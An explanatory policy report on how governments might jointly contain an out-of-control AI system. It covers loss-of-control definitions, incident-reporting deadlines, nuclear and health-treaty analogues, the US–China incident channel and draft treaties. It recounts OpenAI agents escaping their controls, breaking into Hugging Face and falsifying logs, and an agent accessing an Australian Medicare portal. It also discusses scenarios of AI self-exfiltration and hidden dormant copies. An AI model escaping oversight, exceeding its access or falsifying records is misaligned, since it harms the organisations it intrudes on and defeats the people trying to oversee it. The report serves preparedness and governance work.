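# International emergency containment of advanced AI systems, and how it compares with unilateral shutdown

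## What emergency containment is, and why one country's off switch may not suffice

International emergency containment of AI is a proposed arrangement in which several governments, through an agreed body or procedure, would stop a dangerous AI system from spreading or doing further harm. It would apply in the hours and days after prevention has failed. Little of it has been put in place, and its proponents have borrowed a good deal from nuclear, chemical and health emergencies, where states already accept some common rules.

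Suppose a company runs one AI system in data centres in three countries. Engineers in country A discover that the system has taken over accounts it had no permission to use and is preparing to disrupt a power grid. The government of A can order every operator on its own territory to switch the system off within the hour. The system keeps running in B and C, where the order has no force and officials may not believe a warning from a rival. A can ask B and C to act, or it can act on their territory itself, by cyberattack or with weapons. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an incident may begin in a single state, but once a system has entrenched itself around the world, stopping it requires either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. Coordinated containment is the attempt to get other countries to act in time by agreement.

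### The terms

People in the field use "loss of control" to mean quite different things. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) applies it to any event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended, and calls a system responsible for such an event a rogue AI. A recent example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended controls and together compromised another AI platform's systems, as Axios recounts in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

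"Rogue" in this sense does not imply malice. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where a system deliberately works against the people supervising it, from accidental loss of control, where, for instance, many automated systems interact faster than anyone can follow. Either kind could require containment.

Other definitions of loss of control are stricter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two with official standing. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The one in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that a system already operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025)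 goes further and reserves the term for humanity losing its power to influence the future, as distinct from somebody losing control of one system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions for one that policymakers could use, and found too little agreement.

The choice of definition may determine when anyone can invoke an emergency agreement. Under the EU wording, a government could invoke it as soon as an operator's shutdown command stopped working reliably. Under the Safety Report's wording, it would have to wait until there was no clear way to regain control. Barnett and Scher's definition might not be met until there was no government left to invoke the agreement. Vermeer's broad definition suits emergency planning best, provided that something else, such as a severity threshold, excludes trivial malfunctions.

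Containment means limiting what a system can reach, run on or copy itself to. For example, technicians contain a system when they disconnect its data centre from the internet but leave the machines running. Shutdown means stopping the system, for example by ending its program on every server or by cutting the power. Gruetzemacher uses "containment" more broadly, for every step that halts an ongoing incident, including power cuts, though he too allows that the system may survive in a contained state. He uses a separate term, "threat neutralization", for eliminating the threat itself, and warns that lifting containment before then restores the conditions that existed before containment.

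A halt applies to a whole class of AI training or use. Governments that banned every training run above a certain size would be imposing a halt, even if no system had misbehaved.

Compute is the specialised chips, such as graphics processors, on which companies train and run AI systems, and the data centres that hold them. Barnett and Scher explain that governments tend to try to control compute first because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and their supply chain is concentrated. They add that this may not last, since better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs, and more countries could learn to make their own chips.

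Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and the file that stores them is the trained model. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes this file, so anyone who has downloaded it has the weights on their own disk.

### Why a model can be in many places

A model's weights do not normally change while it is in use, so every server can load the same weights and run independently. A company that wants to serve more customers adds more servers, often in several countries. Because the servers do not depend on a central machine, there is, as Axios puts it, no single plug to pull that would shut them all down.

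A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and sending it between data centres at ten gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes. Running the model is harder, because the receiving machine needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once. At this size, that means buying and powering several expensive chips that work together. Controls on compute therefore restrict running copies but do very little about inactive ones, which can be stored almost anywhere.

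Switching off a server stops the program but doesn't delete its file from the disk or any copies stored elsewhere. A government that shuts down a harmless system by mistake can therefore restart it, but in a real emergency the surviving copies are the central problem. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system under containment could place dormant clones on scattered devices and restart itself once the restrictions relax.

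### Three situations

What other governments can usefully do depends on where the system and its copies are.

If the system runs only in its developer's data centre, the government of the country where the data centre is located can shut it down without anyone else's permission, by ordering the company to stop or having the electricity cut. The hard parts are noticing the problem in time and having practised the shutdown. Foreign governments still have an interest, mostly because they have to rely on someone else's assurance that nothing got out of the data centre.

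If the system runs in known data centres in several states, as in the example above, each site has a known location, owner and government. The technical work is much the same as for a single data centre, repeated at each site. The difficulty is getting all the governments to act at nearly the same moment. In a staggered shutdown, the system could copy itself from any site still running, and a system that responds to threats could take the first shutdown as a warning. An agreed procedure probably adds most in this case, because the people who could stop the system already have the means to do so.

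If copies have reached unknown machines, consent is still necessary but helps much less, because Country B may sincerely agree to switch off every infected computer on its territory without knowing which ones they are. Barnett and Scher compare the problem to computer worms and suggest preparations such as wider checks on customers' identities. Vermeer, who looked only at extreme measures with global reach, concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide. He also concluded that one country acting alone at short notice would run great risks and probably get an inadequate result. Gruetzemacher divides such cases by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". He thinks response plans are useless in the impossible cases, and would put the effort into engineering done beforehand, such as fitting energy infrastructure with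 physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately lets copies spread to unknown machines before any emergency begins. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how widely a model could spread before stopping it became infeasible. One possible test they suggest for withholding a model is whether the world could still enforce a stop after its release.

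Officials may not know whether the system is confined or has spread. Finding no stray copies is weak evidence that none exist, because a stored file produces no activity for a monitor to detect. If a government wrongly assumes the system is confined, it loses hours in which its neighbours could have helped. Wrongly assuming that the system has spread may lead it to accept enormous damage, for instance to communications or power supplies, for no benefit.

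### What "without unilateral shutdown" means

Coordinated containment, often contrasted with unilateral shutdown, rules out one state striking, sabotaging or disconnecting systems in another state that has not agreed. It still allows a state to switch off machines on its own soil, even though foreign customers may lose a service they depend on. It also allows a shutdown, even a worldwide one, that all the affected states have accepted, whether years earlier in a treaty or by telephone during the emergency.

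Some cases fall between these. Country A might order a company headquartered in A to switch off servers that the company owns in country B. A sends no soldiers and hacks no systems, and B may well welcome the shutdown. But the measure takes effect on B's territory, so it rests on consent only if B has accepted it. If B says nothing, its consent is in doubt, which is a good reason to settle such cases beforehand.

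### Where the idea comes from

Proposals for an international emergency brake date from at least 2023, when some calls for AI treaties and new institutions began to include emergency plans. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) is one of the more detailed proposals. It addresses the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, although the current version has a later date. Miotti wanted governments to found a single multinational institution for research on the most advanced AI and to prohibit everyone else from training models with more than 10^24 arithmetical operations. The institution would also maintain a "kill switch", consisting of monitoring to detect danger, an alarm to alert the responsible officials, and the means to halt development or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills and time how long they took to stop a training run.

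The AI scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the third International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) asked for something looser. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would work out a global contingency plan together. An international body would convene them and see that states adopted minimum precautions, including registers of models and "tripwires", meaning warning signs agreed in advance. The statement does not give that body the power to switch anything off. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took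 part, raised this gap in a New York Times report by Meaghan Tobin, asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves autonomously.

Barnett and Scher proposed the most ambitious version of the idea in May 2025. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and their agenda represents the views of that team rather than the whole institute. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. The use they favour most is a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, potentially for decades.

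Emergency containment corresponds to only one stage of this scheme, which Barnett and Scher call acute risk mitigation. Their example is an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control and tries to gain power. A pause of months or years would follow, and then the long moratorium. They think emergency measures alone are not enough, because developers would go on to build another dangerous system. That argument depends on their view, which many readers will not share, that catastrophe is the default outcome of building AI far more capable than people. Their case for having an off switch needs much weaker assumptions. A government that thinks disaster unlikely could still want the ability to stop a system, and Barnett and Scher point out that the same infrastructure would help against terrorism.

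The strongest worry about the Off Switch is who would control it. Barnett and Scher name the United States government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities, but a switch controlled by the United States alone could produce the unilateral shutdown that coordinated containment is supposed to avoid. They acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse and prefer a treaty that binds all parties equally. They also worry that human hackers could gain access to the switch, or that a misaligned AI could do so and use it against other AI systems. They admit that nobody has yet produced a detailed design.

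As of November 2026, there appears to be no international body with the power to order the containment or shutdown of an AI system across borders. This finding is provisional, because several UN and European bodies deal with AI and their mandates could include powers that commentators have overlooked. But people calling for such a body write as though none exists. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official argues that it is still unclear who takes charge when AI goes wrong, even after the Security Council met on the subject in September. The official urges attention to a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an agency to oversee frontier AI. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international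 body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). By containment they chiefly meant keeping models isolated from outside networks at the start, so even this body, as described, would have no power to give orders in an emergency.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents, and were still working out its details in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says anything like an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

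## Recognising an emergency and warning other governments

A channel like the one the United States and China are setting up is useful only if officials learn of an incident in time to send a warning through it. Somebody first has to notice that a system is out of control and tell a government. Officials then have to judge how serious the incident is and, if they can, find out whose system caused it. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, give some idea of how long this takes.

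### From first sign to foreign warning

In the earlier example of a company whose system runs in countries A, B and C, the company's own engineers usually have the best chance of noticing trouble first, because they hold the logs, which automatically record the commands the system gave and the machines it contacted. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), finds that detection currently depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. But a model may behave differently in use than in a test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run and modify it where its developer cannot see. In such cases, the first sign of trouble may come from a victim, such as a power company in B.

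The engineers then tell the government of A, if the law requires it or they judge that they should. They have reasons to wait, since an early report may be mistaken and a correct one may lead to lawsuits and investigations.

Next, officials in A assess how serious the incident is. If a program ignores one stop command in a laboratory, its developer can deal with it. The same behaviour in a system connected to a power grid may justify alerting a minister immediately.

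Attribution means finding out whose system was responsible and whether a person was directing it. Investigators may recognise a company's model from its traffic without knowing whether it acted alone or whether a foreign intelligence service had stolen it and was directing it.

Finally, A notifies B and C, though it can do this before finishing the earlier steps. A useful notice would identify the model, describe how to recognise its activity and list the machines to isolate. If A waits until it is certain of the cause, B and C lose time to act, but if it sends too many false alarms, they may stop listening.

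### Where the time went in two incidents

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

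In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on September 10.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Developer learns that its agents were involved | July 20 (day 9) | August (between day 44 and day 74) |
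| Victim knows of the access | July 16 at the latest (day 5) | September 10 (day 84) |

The slow step in the Hugging Face case was identifying the attackers. OpenAI discovered that they were its own agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in sooner, but a victim can rarely tell whose agents are attacking it. The falsified logs are worrying because investigators would normally rely on logs to find out.

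In the Medicare case, at least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew of the access. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the Australian government heard of it, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Whatever the exact date, detection took longer than reporting. The reporting delay would have been easier to avoid, though, because OpenAI already knew something was wrong. It may have spent some of that time establishing what the agent had done.

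Neither incident threatened a catastrophe. A company whose system was visibly attacking a power grid would presumably report the attack sooner, but a more capable system might hide its activity better and could copy itself to another data centre within minutes.

### What companies must report

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the European Union, California and New York with China's. The table adds California's ordinary deadline and China's general rules on network security incidents. Those Chinese rules were not written for AI, but they could cover an agent that breaks into a computer system.

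| Place | Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other periods for other harms |
| California | Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days for other "critical safety incidents" |
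| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident |
| China | National measures on reporting network security incidents, in force since November 2025 | For more serious incidents, 1 hour where critical infrastructure is involved and 4 hours for other network operators |

The EU code is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and those who don't sign have to show this another way. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Zhang and colleagues note, so federal officials may depend on a state office or the company itself to tell them.

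Australia would have been warned 7 to 37 days sooner under a 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare access and required a report to the victim's government. The rule would not have shortened the first 44 days of the delay, because such deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its systems poorly can therefore comply fully and still report months late.

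The definition of a reportable incident can also exclude early warnings. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied itself to a foreign server without deceiving or hurting anyone might fall under neither clause, even though this is the kind of incident the foreign government would most want to know about.

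All these reports go to domestic authorities or, in the EU's case, also to European ones. Those authorities would need a second rule for when to pass the information abroad. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the US–China channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

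### Deciding that it is an emergency

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety policies differed on how to escalate a risk. Governments had no common framework for analysing one, and experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best to watch. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition with criteria for detection, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up protected channels for developers' employees to raise the alarm. Direct reports from employees could shorten the first step when the company has not recognised a problem or does not want to.

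Gruetzemacher's incident-management paper, from May 2026, sorts incidents into three classes by severity. In Class 0, responders can deal with the incident without significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, disrupting at most one data centre. Class 1 justifies significant restrictions, such as shutting down whole regions of a cloud service or cutting parts of a network. Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, which would harm perhaps billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He would reserve this shutdown for when humanity is about to lose control over events.

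The Hugging Face attack would probably belong in Class 0, since ending it did not require anyone to restrict infrastructure.

The scale is awkward for issuing warnings because it defines each class by the response the incident deserves. An official has to know roughly what response is needed before choosing a class. Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by two other properties, which are closer to things an official could observe. For hostile systems, these are how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A system that is neither very capable nor deeply embedded is a "nuisance rogue". Modestly capable agents spread across many devices form a swarm, and a system that is both capable and embedded is the worst case.

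A foreign warning is probably most useful in the remaining case, when a capable system has only just escaped. The system then still depends on machines that people can identify and has not yet built up spare copies elsewhere. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window and expects it to be short.

For accidents, he considers speed and how tightly the systems are connected instead of capability. In a "cascade event", for example, AI systems trigger one another, much as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash, and no warning between governments would arrive in time. He therefore wants automatic circuit-breakers, installed beforehand, that disconnect systems when activity passes a set limit and are easy to reset. "Slow capture", in which people gradually become too dependent on AI to oversee it, takes years and might never produce a single event to report.

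Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone chooses Class 2 measures, but concedes that such confidence may be impossible to obtain quickly. His paper does not cover detection or verification. He also doubts that incidents will escalate gradually through the classes. Once an incident spreads beyond one data centre, he expects copies or cooperating agents in many places rather than in just two or three. If he is right, a government that waited for an incident to reach Class 1 before warning its neighbours might miss the period when a warning could help, which is a reason to share information about some Class 0 incidents too.

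China already has a general emergency system that could cover AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. A national plan released in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. That September, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

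Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies for the first two phases, preparedness and monitoring. In these policies, a developer commits in advance to particular precautions if a model proves to have certain dangerous abilities. Preparedness would include writing down the tests, thresholds and precautions. Monitoring would include running the tests at set intervals, and a result above a threshold would serve as the early warning. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

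The proposal is mostly about prevention, as the paper acknowledges. It compares frontier safety policies to fire-resistant building codes and leaves emergency measures, the equivalent of fire escapes, to others. It also notes that existing Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophe. The paper treats an AI event as a catastrophe if it could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It describes this threshold as consistent with both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, so Chinese and American officials might agree fairly easily on what counts as a catastrophe. If governments used the threshold to trigger warnings, it would have to refer to expected harm, because a warning issued after casualties had been counted would come too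 late to be of much use.

### Blaming a state or blaming a machine

A government under attack may care more about who attacked it than about how severe the attack is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, each time with different players. The players acted as senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each two-hour session had two turns.

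In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and the players had to recommend a response before anyone knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

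The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, because a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help.

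A warning can also help keep other governments from mistaking a loss of control for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI system developed in China escapes and attacks American hospitals. If Beijing says nothing, officials in Washington may well conclude that Beijing ordered the attack. If Beijing admits early that the system is out of control, and they believe it, they would be more likely to cooperate. But a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same message, so Beijing would need to provide evidence, such as logs that American engineers could check.

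The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps in the first hours, before working out who was responsible. But players who did not know whether more attacks were coming said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses.

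Four sessions can support only limited conclusions. According to the report, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. More importantly, nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have answered the call or believed what it heard. Still, the finding that players depended on attribution seems fairly safe, because it came up in every session.

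### How states report nuclear accidents

People who propose warning systems for AI often look to nuclear accidents, for which states have had a treaty for 40 years. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The outside world found out two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force in October.

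The duty to notify arises when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state whose own facility had the accident, or which has jurisdiction or control over the people or company involved, must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA.

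The notifying state must then promptly send any information it has that would help others limit the harm. Under the Convention, this includes the facility involved, the "assumed or established" cause, the nature and quantity of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and protective measures taken or planned. The state sends updates at intervals until the emergency ends. The IAEA passes the notification on to the other parties, its member states and anyone else who may be affected. The notifying state must, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer other states' questions promptly. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

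Much of this would carry over to AI. A likely release is enough to trigger the duty, so a state can't wait until something has crossed the border. The first message can give an assumed cause, so a state can send it before investigators have finished, which deals with part of the problem that the RAND players faced. Similar wording on jurisdiction could oblige two states to report the same incident if a company based in one lost control of a system in a data centre in the other.

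The Convention also has weaknesses that could carry over to an AI agreement. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for late notice. Under a separate article, states may report accidents outside the listed civilian activities, including those with nuclear weapons, but are not obliged to. Governments would very probably want the same freedom for military AI.

The larger difference is that other countries can detect a nuclear accident from the radiation it releases. Sweden detected the Soviet accident with its own instruments, so a government that hides a large release today should expect its neighbours to find out. A stolen or escaped model leaves no comparable trace in the air. Australia took 84 days to learn of the access to its own portal.

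### How states report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and contain more detailed machinery. Under them, national officials should assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. For other events the officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
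- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office it has designated in advance. The state then keeps sending information such as laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.

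WHO can also act on reports from other sources. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply or acknowledge the request. If the state refuses WHO's offer to work together on the outbreak and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

Declaring an international emergency is a separate step. WHO's Director-General consults the affected state and a committee of experts, then decides whether the event is extraordinary, endangers other states through international spread and may need a coordinated response. Neither the state nor the committee can veto the decision. A declaration normally comes with temporary recommendations, which do not bind states and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. An AI body could work in a similar way or put such decisions to a vote of states.

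Officials could easily adapt the four questions to AI by asking whether an incident is serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, whether it could spread to systems in other countries, and whether other governments are likely to block the model or the service. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met the test on the second and third questions, since the agents did something unplanned and had already got into another organisation's systems. The Medicare access would have qualified too, because it involved a foreign government's portal from the start. Both incidents would probably have fallen below a threshold based on deaths or damage.

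The power to use unofficial reports may be the more valuable feature for AI. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. An international office could take a report from a victim and ask the governments of the countries where the main AI developers are based to check those companies' systems within a day. This would address the delay in identifying the source of an attack. No such office appears to exist.

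The Regulations also show that a well-designed procedure can be slow. WHO picked up the first public report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. The expert committee met on January 22 and 23 and was divided, and the Director-General declared an emergency on January 30, a month after the first report. That was arguably too slow for a virus, and a process that slow would be useless for starting containment of software, though a formal declaration might still help to keep governments cooperating in the following weeks.

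### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have taken the first steps towards an AI-specific warning arrangement. Chinese state radio reports in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) that the two governments first discussed AI in their existing trade talks, just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments published the outcome of the visit.

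The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The fact sheet also says that the two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

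The Chinese text, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists eight points of agreement. In the seventh, the two sides agree to set up a China–US dialogue on artificial intelligence, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The next dialogue will take place in November. Xinhua also reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which is separate from the AI channel.

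The US and Chinese accounts of the channel match closely, but they differ on what to call the technology. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House presented "super intelligence" as a term the leaders had agreed to use. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and Beijing's own text keeps "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly a matter of politeness, but drafters will have to be careful because a duty to report "super intelligence" incidents could be read as covering only the most advanced systems.

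Both texts record an agreement to establish a channel but do not oblige either government to use it. By contrast, the nuclear convention states who must notify whom, when the duty arises and what the message must contain.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel through which the United States and China would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said publicly who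 would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The trigger is also undefined, and the experts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, his colleague at the Brookings Institution, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

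These proposals would produce very different channels. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face attack, assuming the platform's servers were in the United States, and China would have received notice that an American company's agents had broken into another company. Chan's trigger probably would not have. Triolo's lower threshold would give officials practice and show them early what is going wrong, but it would also require each government to tell its main rival about its companies' failures fairly often, which may be too much to ask at present. Neither trigger would have helped Australia, which is not a party to the arrangement.

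Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at a leading Chinese think tank, makes a similar proposal in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. She calls for a mechanism for warning of risks and reporting security incidents, together with red lines for high-risk behaviour. Her article is not an official position, but it is an encouraging sign that experts on both sides have the same kind of arrangement in mind.

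The channel also has no public response time. For a message to reach a hospital's engineers within minutes, both sides need technical staff on duty with the authority to pass it straight on. Triolo expects that some technical staff would have to work on this full time, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutes. He thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A detailed warning about how a model escaped would reveal a good deal about the model, and possibly how to make another one escape.

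The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Trump said it was good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When a reporter asked what that would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

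The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This could lower the risk of one kind of accident, but it does not establish who would be told if one happened.

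None of these statements gives a starting date for the channel, a contact point or a threshold. The two governments could settle the contact point first. Every party to the nuclear convention must keep one available around the clock, and Washington and Beijing could each name a duty officer without revealing anything about their models.

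## Who would decide, and by what rule

A duty officer can pass on a warning but usually has no authority to disconnect anything, so somebody else has to decide whether to act. In the example of a system running in countries A, B and C, the three governments could each decide differently, or they could agree beforehand that one body will decide for all of them. Several groups have drafted rules for such a body or a similar one. The drafts differ widely on who decides, and they contain little about a dangerous system that is already running.

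### Four proposals

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team, which includes Barnett and Scher. It aims to halt progress toward "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24.

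An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both must agree before the Council can do anything new. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, coordinate inspections and review training runs. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council may invite other states to join a debate, but they get no vote.

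The Technical Body has two powers that would be useful in an emergency. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour while monitoring a training run, it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The Director-General can also change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. If waiting would pose a security risk, these changes take effect immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

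Neither power clearly covers a system that has finished training. In the example, the Technical Body could stop the company from training a successor, but it might not be able to make B and C disconnect the copies running there. The MIRI team acknowledges that its framework focuses on training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

A could instead use the dispute procedure. B would have 36 hours to acknowledge A's concern and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could require restrictions or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military action. A state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may also take such action first, and the Council reviews it afterwards. But an accidental escape might not be a violation, and five days is far too long if copies spread within minutes.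 The team shortened the deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because digital developments can spread so quickly, and it concedes that even five may be too many.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) deals with emergencies more directly but leaves the decisions to each state. Every party must develop emergency plans and test them regularly. Each plan must show that the state can quickly stop a dangerous training run or keep a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off the interface through which customers' programs use it. The second measure applies to a model already in use, so it is closer to containment than anything the Technical Body could order.

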